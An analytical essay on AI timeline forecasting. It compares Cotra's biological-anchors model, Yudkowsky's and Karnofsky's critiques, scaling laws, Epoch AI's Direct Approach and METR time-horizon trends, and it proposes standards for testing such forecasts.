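Some people suspect that AI needs more computing power than the brain estimates suggest, because a machine might have to imitate every molecule that passes between neurons. Detailed simulation does use far more power than a brain. *Information Thermodynamics* puts the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer at about 400,000 watts, compared with 10 to 20 for a human brain. Yudkowsky accepts that copying a particular person's brain might require such detail, but finds it absurd to think that every molecule is essential to intelligence. He takes more seriously the possibility that slow chemical changes inside neurons do important computing that Moravec missed.

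Even a proof that a mind can run on far less computation than a brain uses would not show that Cotra's dates are too late, because people might take a century to work out how to build such a mind. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he wouldn't bet on software over 100 times as efficient as the brain if AI arrives in the coming decades. Experience so far favours him. Programs are more efficient than the brain at arithmetic, but training runs that used far more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime have not produced human-level AI.

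### The prediction that GPT would level off

Cotra's calculation requires large neural networks to keep improving with more compute. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He suspected that if developers enlarged the exact GPT design to her estimate of human size and trained it with 2021 methods, its prediction error would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He thought it would behave about as well as he expected GPT-4 to, which was not released until 2023, but not much better.

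This prediction is only about the unchanged design. Cotra's human-sized model had 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Developers changed both the design and the training as they built larger models, so the later models don't test the prediction.

A looser version of the prediction, that deep learning would stall at about the level of GPT-4, has failed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held. METR has also found that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks.

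These two results are evidence about different things. A typical scaling law has the form

error = E + A / C^b

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, and A and b are numbers fitted to existing models. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and a million times as much removes half. Each tenfold increase reduces the error by less than the previous one, even though the law continues to hold.

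Yudkowsky's prediction could have come true in two ways. The error could have stopped following the curve, but Alexander's report that the laws have mostly held is good evidence against that. Or the error could have kept following the curve while further improvements in predicting words added little useful ability. The evidence on this is less clear, because much of the progress since 2024 came from models that reason at length before answering, and the scaling law doesn't measure that. Nobody knows how far developers would have got just by training larger models on text.

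### What counts as the same method

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find methods that needed less computing power than the one Cotra had based her estimate on. He gave the example of the mixture-of-experts design, though he didn't expect it to succeed. He said a successful version would still be deep learning, but would throw off Cotra's estimate if it cut the computing power needed faster than by half every two years.

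Mixture-of-experts did succeed, and developers now use it in many of their largest models. They also adopted two other important changes. Each affects a different part of Cotra's calculation:

| Change | How it works | What it alters in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Each input uses only part of the network | The fixed ratio of compute to parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards good results, such as a program that passes its tests | How many examples the model needs, and how long each takes |
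| Longer reasoning | The model writes out many steps before it answers | The compute used to run a model, which Cotra's training total leaves out |

All three still use neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. If "the same method" means deep learning, the method has not changed, and the prediction that it would stall was wrong. The method has changed if the phrase means the exact GPT recipe of 2021, but nobody has tested whether that recipe would have stalled. Yudkowsky's defenders therefore cannot use either definition to show both that the method changed and that the old one stalled.

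Cotra's numbers did fail by the critic's own standard. He had set the threshold at a twofold fall in costs over two years, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, costs fall ninefold in that time. But most of that improvement came in a form that her model could accommodate. Crox corrected the growth rate and kept the rest of the calculation.

Alexander had understood Yudkowsky to mean a more radical change, one that couldn't be expressed as faster algorithmic progress. He compares it to the invention of the aeroplane, and finds that nothing like it had happened by early 2026. His reading of Yudkowsky is fair, since Yudkowsky wrote that the builders of AI would use "an algorithmically different approach" from the one Cotra imagined. Longer reasoning partly fits Yudkowsky's description because it moves computation from training a model to running it. Alexander thinks this change was too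 small to count, and it didn't make training compute irrelevant.

He gives Yudkowsky more credit for the dates. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, because either deep learning would produce it soon or researchers would have decades to find something better. Having two possible routes does make an early date more likely. If deep learning has a 40% chance of succeeding by 2050, and a new method has a 40% chance if deep learning fails, the combined chance is 64%.

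Alexander says the first possibility came true. That is premature, because although deep learning has advanced much faster than Cotra expected, it hasn't yet produced human-level AI. Both routes could also fail if deep learning stalls and researchers spend decades looking for a replacement. Karnofsky argued in 2021 that nobody should confidently expect a new method to dominate by 2040. Neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he thought researchers had probably switched methods more often in the past because those methods were making less progress. Five years later, his view looks better than Yudkowsky's.

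### The soft upper bound

Cotra's estimate might be useful even if nobody builds AI in the way she described. People can reach the same goal by several routes, and they will take whichever becomes practical first:

arrival date = the earliest date at which any route works

If a route that needs a lot of computing power would work by 2052, finding one that needs less can only make AI arrive sooner. Cotra's calculation would then give a soft upper bound, a date by which AI will probably have arrived. Cotra made this argument herself, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes. She thought her model probably gave too high a chance of AI by 2025, since collecting data and testing systems takes time. She also thought it probably gave too low a chance by 2075, since people would probably have found another route by then. She treated her results as a central estimate because she thought these errors might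 roughly cancel.

Yudkowsky replied that the bound assumes her route would work at all, which he thought probably false. His imaginary opponents then present him with a dilemma:

- If Cotra's route would work at roughly the cost she calculated, better methods can only reduce that cost. Her estimate is then predictably too high, but it is also a useful upper bound.
- If her route might not work, the true cost could be higher than she calculated. Her estimate is then a poor upper bound, but nobody can say in advance that it is too high.

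He concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two criticisms. He says people can learn very little from biological estimates about when AI will arrive, and that his own understanding of the field independently suggests Cotra's dates are too late.

This makes his position consistent, but it removes most of the support for his claim about dates. That claim now depends on an independent model that he hardly describes, and he says he has never tried to make himself name a median year. He does give general reasons to expect AI to need less computing power over time: knowledge accumulates, and researchers look for more efficient methods. But Cotra's model already included such a decline, so he needed a reason to expect a faster one than she assumed. Data from 2020 to 2025 showed that the decline was faster, but he offered no measurement that would have revealed this in advance.

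Yudkowsky suggests a way for people who insist on the biological figures to use them. Researchers who know almost nothing about minds might have to repeat evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. As they learn more, the requirement falls toward the computation of a single brain. He reckons that gradient descent has already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. This treats evolution as an upper limit and the brain as a lower limit, much as Karnofsky would, although the lower limit contradicts Yudkowsky's own view that minds can need less computation than brains. He calls it a clever argument for people whose mistakes he can't all correct, and says that he doesn't think this way himself.

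Karnofsky's main reply in 2021 was that Yudkowsky had attacked the estimates as a forecast of the most likely date, when they were better at setting limits. He agreed that the exact GPT design probably wouldn't produce transformative AI, but thought something fairly similar would be a strong contender, given enough compute and several more decades to improve the methods and build training environments. Yudkowsky had called the assumption that such a design would work tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky called a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true".

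He also defended using evolution's total computation as a reference point, because people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. One commenter objected that research and evolution search for solutions so differently that the computation one needs can't be inferred from the computation the other used. A reply pointed out that this difference alone is no reason to think research needs more. That answers the objection well, because anyone who wants an upper bound needs to show only that research is no more wasteful than evolution, whereas Moravec's method depended on AI needing about as much computation as a brain.

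Karnofsky derives only loose limits from this. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100, and he could sympathise with anyone who put the 2060 figure between 25% and 75%. He expected there to be enough compute by 2060 to train models ten times the size of the brain, and enough by 2100 to match all the animal brains in history. He still left a one-third chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100, partly because compute can't guarantee suitable training data or a way to let a system practise the most important tasks millions of times.

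A loose ceiling can still narrow the forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies between about 10^28 FLOP, the effective compute of the largest training runs of 2025 in 2020 terms, and 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's figure for evolution. Spreading the probability evenly over those 13 orders of magnitude gives each about 8%. If evolution had used 10^60 FLOP, the range would span 32 orders of magnitude and each would get about 3%. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, as it has recently, learning that evolution used 10^41 FLOP rather than 10^60 would raise the forecaster's probability of reaching the requirement next year from about 3% to about 8%.

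An even spread is a crude assumption, and the example depends on the ceiling being sound. But Yudkowsky says that estimates of 10^43 or 10^46 operations for evolution had no effect at all on his expectations. Ignoring such estimates is defensible only for someone who has much better information about the requirement. His critique holds that people know almost nothing about it, and people in that position benefit most from even a loose limit.

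### Humbali and the direction of uncertainty

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that anyone unsure about an early date for AI should move it later. The argument uses entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread. Someone who expects AI soon concentrates probability in fewer years than Cotra did, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali reasons that people who might be wrong should be less confident, so they should move toward higher entropy and therefore shift their median toward 2050.

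Yudkowsky refutes this with the forecast described earlier, whose median is 50,000 years away. It has far more entropy than Cotra's, so by Humbali's reasoning it should be the least overconfident. But it gives almost no chance of AI arriving in the next thousand years, which even Humbali admits is overconfident.

The mathematics shows where Humbali goes wrong. Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived. If the median wait is m years, the entropy in bits is

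H = log2(e × m / ln 2)

This comes to 5.9 bits for a median of 15 years, 6.9 bits for 30 years and 17.6 bits for 50,000 years. Humbali is right that a later median has higher entropy, but only because he measures the spread in years, so that each doubling of the wait adds one bit. If he measured it in orders of magnitude, all three forecasts would have the same entropy, since they would differ only in position and not in shape. Being ignorant gives a forecaster no reason to choose one unit over the other, so maximising entropy can't identify the humblest date.

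Admitting that a forecast might be wrong often widens it in both directions, making very early and very late dates more likely. If a bell-shaped forecast is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of five years, the chance of AI before 2035 is about 0.1%. Increasing the standard deviation to fifteen years raises that chance to about 16% and leaves the median at 2050.

To move the median, a forecaster needs evidence about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky says events usually take longer than he guesses, so he moves his dates a little later, though not toward 2050 in particular. Other people's forecasts can also be evidence if those people know things he doesn't. He gives Cotra's forecast no weight because he has examined her method and rejected it, but his refutation of Humbali doesn't establish that he was right to reject it.

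Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali, and that he wrote the character after meeting someone who did. Karnofsky doesn't argue that way either. He says the biological estimates give people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He does place a burden of proof on early dates, and he lowered his own probability for 2060 from 60–65% to 50% because of it. This requires the additional premise that claims of dramatic change usually turn out to be wrong or premature. The premise is reasonable, but it comes from experience with such claims, whereas Humbali tried to derive the same result from uncertainty alone.

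One reader of Karnofsky's reply added that the burden of proof changes when people have to decide what to do. Someone estimating the date may reasonably ask for strong evidence that AI will come soon, but anyone who proposes to postpone all preparation should have strong evidence that it won't. Alexander makes a similar point about critics who took the flaws in Cotra's model as a reason to assume that life would continue as normal, although the most serious flaw had made her date later.

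## What a forecaster would have to know

A forecaster could do without the brain altogether if somebody knew how much ability a given amount of compute buys. The conversion premise treats this as one step. Since 2020 researchers have learned to break it into smaller ones:

- how far extra training compute reduces a model's prediction error
- how far a lower error improves its scores on particular tasks
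- which scores would amount to human-level AI

Researchers have good formulas for the error, patchy ones for task scores, and mostly opinions about which scores would be enough. To get a date, the forecaster also needs to know how fast compute and efficiency will grow. Researchers have measured their growth since 2020, but future growth depends on budgets, power supplies and how much research AI systems do themselves.

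### From compute to prediction error

A language model's prediction error, or loss, is high when it gives a low probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance between size and text, as Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* recounts. They fitted the formula

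L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is again the floor on the error. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against text. With the best choice for each budget C, the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to

1 / C^(αβ / (α + β))

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* puts α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so the combined exponent is about 0.15. At that rate, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor, and a million times as much removes 88%.

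This is the best-established part of the chain. Barnett and Besiroglu write in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) that such curves persist over many orders of magnitude and also fit data other than text. The numbers in the formula are less certain than its shape. Hoffmann's result roughly implies that the training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. That is faster than Cotra had assumed, so a tenfold larger estimate of the brain multiplies her training requirement by 100 instead of 63. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers tried to replicate the DeepMind curve-fitting behind Hoffmann's result and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind had presented.

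Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in long extrapolations. Epoch AI gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. Cutting the error above the floor to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much compute at the central estimates, but about 60 million times as much if both exponents are 0.05 lower.

### From prediction error to task scores

A lower prediction error doesn't always make a model better at a task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend. The details of a test could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved smoothly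 while another's did not, though both groups used some of the same training text. One difference between their tests was the number of answer choices.

Some of this irregularity comes from comparing models trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that prediction error corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same. That helps a developer planning a larger version of an existing model, but someone forecasting AI ten years ahead can't assume that the data will stay the same.

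Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out prediction error and went straight from compute to scores. Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. They fitted it to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks the average error was 4.7% of the true score, ranging from under 1% on a set of science questions to 13% on a set of programming problems.

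These results are good evidence that compute predicts scores when researchers keep the design, the data and the ratio of text to model size fixed. But they extrapolate by a factor of only 6.7, which is about fourteen months of growth if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. OpenAI extrapolated further, predicting GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because those models' results varied too much. A forecaster therefore can't fit such a curve until models have begun to do the task.

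Forecasting a whole industry requires a looser relation between compute and performance, because developers use different designs and data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score that developers can reasonably expect from a given amount of compute in initial training. They drew a curve that 98% of openly released models fell below, then checked whether it still held for models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept doing better with the same compute.

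The compute needed for a given score fell in mathematics and barely changed elsewhere. If this pattern lasts, no single rate of algorithmic progress will describe every task. But most of the periods were three months long, and the researchers tested their curves only within the range of compute they had already seen. Compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. For a flat line that ignored compute, the predicted share of newer models below the line was off by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

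The hardest abilities to forecast are those that nobody has started to measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that although an experiment could refute the claim that error falls along a power law, none could refute the claim that unexpected abilities will appear as error falls, because that claim doesn't specify the abilities or the compute they need. For the same reason, nobody can use it to predict when those abilities will appear.

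### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to skip task scores. They asked how low a model's prediction error must be before an expert can't tell its writing from a person's. Their assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence", so a model whose scientific papers pass for a scientist's must be at least as competent as the scientist. The calculation has five steps:

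1. Choose a task and the length of text over which the model must pass for a person. Epoch AI chose writing a scientific paper.
2. Calculate how many tokens an ideal judge, who knows exactly how people and the model write, would need to tell them apart.
3. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because human judges make less use of the evidence.
4. Use the scaling law to find the training compute at which a human judge would need more tokens than the chosen length.
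5. Find the year when a developer can afford that much effective compute.

For a judge who wants to be 90% sure, the second and third steps come to about

tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown / (L − E)

Epoch AI's median estimate of the slowdown is 53, meaning that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to identify a model. Epoch AI puts the error of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, at about 0.23 above the floor. At that level, an ideal judge would identify Chinchilla after about 8 tokens, and a human after about 400 tokens, or 300 words. For the length of a scientific paper, Epoch AI uses a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. To pass as human over 21,000 tokens, a model would need an error above the floor about a fiftieth of Chinchilla's. Reaching that would take roughly 10^35 FLOP without better algorithms. In *A proposed method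 for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett gave 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP as his central estimate and 10^40 as a reasonable upper limit.

Because error falls so slowly with compute, uncertainty about the judges produces much larger uncertainty about the compute required. A tenfold change in either the length or the slowdown changes the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's range for the length spans two orders of magnitude, which translates to 13 orders of magnitude of compute. That is as wide as the gap between the medians of Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Epoch AI took its ranges for both the length and the slowdown from polls of its own researchers.

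Epoch AI treats the calculated compute as an upper bound, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists. It therefore moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way down, on a logarithmic scale, towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run when it built the model, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32. With its projections for spending, chips and algorithms, the model produces a 57% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030. The median arrival year is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084.

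Epoch AI revised several inputs after launching the model in May 2023, and says the output isn't its researchers' overall view. Convergence Analysis changed the length and the slowdown within limits it found plausible, which made some of the medians decades later. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used inputs from participants in a forecasting tournament. Their figures for algorithms and investment still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the participants gave that less than a 20% chance. They evidently disagreed with the model's estimate of how much compute would be enough, or with its assumption that some amount would be.

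The premise is weakest where a few words matter more than the rest. Prediction error is an average over every token, and a paper with one false step in a proof can resemble a sound paper almost everywhere else. The slowdown factor adds to the problem because a slower judge lets a weaker model pass. The calculated requirement therefore falls when the judge gets worse, even though the model is no better at science. Barnett also reduced research to writing papers, reasoning that good and honest papers presumably come from a process that includes the experiments. This is a fair assumption about people, but a model that imitates papers can describe an experiment that nobody ran.

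*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) recommended publishing the work but described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The result holds only if the scaling law continues and the simplified accounts of language and human judges are accurate enough. For instance, the calculation assumes that judges update slowly but always in the right direction, whereas real judges also misread evidence.

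The Direct Approach's main advantage over biological anchors is that people can test it before transformative AI arrives. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested timing volunteers as they try to identify a model's writing, which would measure the slowdown. They also suggested calculating how much compute should be enough for chess or Go and comparing the results with the compute programs had needed. They had done neither when they published, and Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

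### Time horizons and the choice of threshold

Forecasters now often use a measure that is closer to ordinary work. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, s is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

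Hours of work are easier to compare with a job than exam marks are, but a forecaster still has to judge how many hours would be enough. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had thought this required an 80% horizon of three years. In early 2026 he cut his median requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

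Kokotajlo may well be right, since using a new system is a reasonable way to learn about the threshold. But he had no formula relating horizons to the work of a software company. If horizons double every four months, as he estimates, dividing the required horizon by three brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so faster growth in horizons must explain much of the remaining shift. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the AI Futures team has also guessed that AI needs a horizon of only a few weeks to a few months to start seriously speeding up its own development. That is a different milestone, and Alexander warns that real-world horizons may not match METR's.

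The threshold is also far longer than the tasks that produced the trend. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 250 times as long. That increase requires eight doublings, which would take less than three years at Kokotajlo's rate. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks from AI systems' results instead of timing people, found a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, the eight doublings would take four years.

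A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* extended the trend in 80% horizons, which were doubling every 125 days, and projected that they would reach one month in February 2029. At the same pace, they would reach a year in about May 2030. Kokotajlo's median is almost two years earlier than that, so his forecast depends on the doublings getting faster. He and the commenter use much the same data but differ in what they expect AI to contribute to its own development.

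Horizons also vary with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on one class of software engineering tasks, those with results that are easy to check, is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four, and considers a factor well above 100 plausible. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. To predict when a whole company could be automated, a forecaster has to decide which class of tasks is most like the bulk of the company's work.

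Even the doubling time depends partly on the test. METR replaced the first version of its tasks in 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven systems in its sample that had results from both versions, and found that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 5.5 months would therefore become 4.6 months without any change in the AI systems. Kokotajlo gave the new version as one of his reasons for revising his estimate from 5.5 to 4 months. The change of test could explain more than half of that revision, but with seven systems the 95% confidence interval runs from almost none of it to all of it.

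### Why training compute is no longer enough

Until about 2024, a forecaster could treat training compute as a fair summary of what went into a leading model. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still scores GPT-5 higher on its capability scale, by roughly as much as the leading models gain in a year. In that study, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which does more computation before it answers.

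This is a problem for any forecast whose requirement is a single training total. Krajewski and colleagues show how one might include the compute used for running a model. They let models attempt programming problems several times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed its tests. They modelled the pass rate Q as

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

where C is training compute, k is now the number of attempts, and the other letters are fitted constants. Extra attempts raised the pass rate along a predictable curve, and helped more when the model had more training compute. Fitted to smaller models and up to 32 attempts, the formula predicted results outside that range with an average error of about 8%.

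The requirement is then a range of combinations of training and running compute instead of one number, because a developer can reach the same score with more training or more attempts. Extra attempts help most when something can pick out the successful one. Programming problems come with tests, but a company that generates a hundred business plans still has to choose between them. Running compute also costs money every time somebody uses the model, so a system might reach the target in a demonstration years before it is cheap enough for ordinary work. Moravec had a similar concern about the price of a machine.

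Supply may not keep its present pace either. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training runs that grew fivefold a year from 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would reach 3 × 10^29 in 2030, so their limit allows the trend to continue for almost the whole period. Feasibility doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for such a run, and the estimate doesn't extend beyond 2030.

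AI systems' contribution to research could have the opposite effect. The formula for the date assumes that supply grows and algorithms improve at fixed rates, but in Davidson's feedback loop both rates depend on how capable AI systems are. The Redwood Research post predicted that AI progress would be a decent amount faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for research.

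Forecasts depend heavily on how much additional research improves algorithms. A commenter on Barnett's proposal put requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP into Davidson's model and got dates of 2029 and 2044. Doubling the assumed return on software research, from 1.25 to 2.5, moved the dates to 2027 and 2033. This return is similar to the production function that Hanson asked Moravec for, and forecasters still have only rough estimates of it.

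### Six orders of magnitude of doubt

In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reply apparently by the essay's author gives a central estimate of about 10^32 FLOP for transformative AI with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The range within one standard deviation, 10^29 to 10^35 FLOP, spans a factor of a million and still leaves out about a third of the probability.

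In years, this doubt is smaller than it sounds. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, six orders of magnitude take

6 / log10(4) ≈ 10 years

and if it grows tenfold a year they take 6 years. Tenfold is close to the growth Alexander reports for 2020 to 2025. Fourfold is roughly what would remain if spending stopped growing while chips improved 1.3-fold and algorithms threefold a year.

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP, which is worth about 10^27 with 2023 algorithms if efficiency triples every year. Starting from there, the dates are:

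| Requirement, FLOP with 2023 algorithms | Fourfold growth | Tenfold growth | Tenfold until 2030, then fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^32 | 2033 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10^35 | 2038 | 2033 | 2035 |

A forecaster unsure of both the requirement and the growth rate would have to allow for any date from 2027 to 2038. A better estimate of the requirement would narrow this range more than a better estimate of the growth rate would. At a fixed growth rate, the dates in the top and bottom rows differ by six to ten years, whereas changing the growth rate moves the date by one year in the top row and five in the bottom row.

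The table leaves out the chance that no amount of compute is enough without a new idea. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10% should multiply the other probabilities by 0.9. Under tenfold growth, a bell-shaped distribution gives an 84% chance that supply reaches the requirement by 2033, which falls to about 76% after this adjustment. Any extra time needed to find the design, collect data or test the system would push the date later.

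### What a fair test needs

Forecasters can check parts of this chain now, but to do so fairly they must fix the target in advance. Kokotajlo's threefold cut was a sensible response to new evidence, but anyone scoring his earlier forecast should still use the three-year threshold. The target must also be observable. A company may never have to choose between losing its engineers and losing its AI, and its managers could disagree about which they would rather lose. A stated share of the company's engineering work, done without human help and checked by outsiders, would be easier to verify.

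The parameters have to be public too, with a record of every change. Epoch AI keeps such a log for its interactive model, so readers can see which inputs it changed after the launch. The public record on AI systems themselves is much less complete. Costa compiled data on 62 systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers had disclosed too little to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. None of the 35 open systems had a METR horizon. His sample is incomplete, but it includes many of the systems that forecasters use, and seven systems are too few to determine whether compute, algorithms or data produced the longer horizons.

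When researchers replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on many of the same systems. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in the rate of progress between two versions would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, if their results vary as much as those he studied. More than one organisation should do the measuring, because METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, and any error in its tasks or methods would affect all 52.

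Forecasters should then make predictions that can be checked before human-level AI arrives. According to Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, performance on the most important general measures should become fairly predictable over short periods. A forecaster can test this by publishing a range of scores expected next year for each amount of compute developers might use. If compute grows as expected but the scores fall outside the range, the conversion from compute to performance is wrong. If compute grows more slowly than expected and the scores are lower by the amount predicted, the forecast of compute supply was wrong but the conversion survives the test. Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts gave critics no such way to tell these errors apart.

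The predictions also need a simple baseline for comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a line to the capability of leading models by release date alone, and finds that capability improves by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A compute-based forecast is worth the extra work only if it predicts the capability of new models better than that line. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, the two will give nearly the same answers. If developers ran short of power or money and training runs stopped growing, the compute-based forecast would slow while the line kept rising at the same rate.
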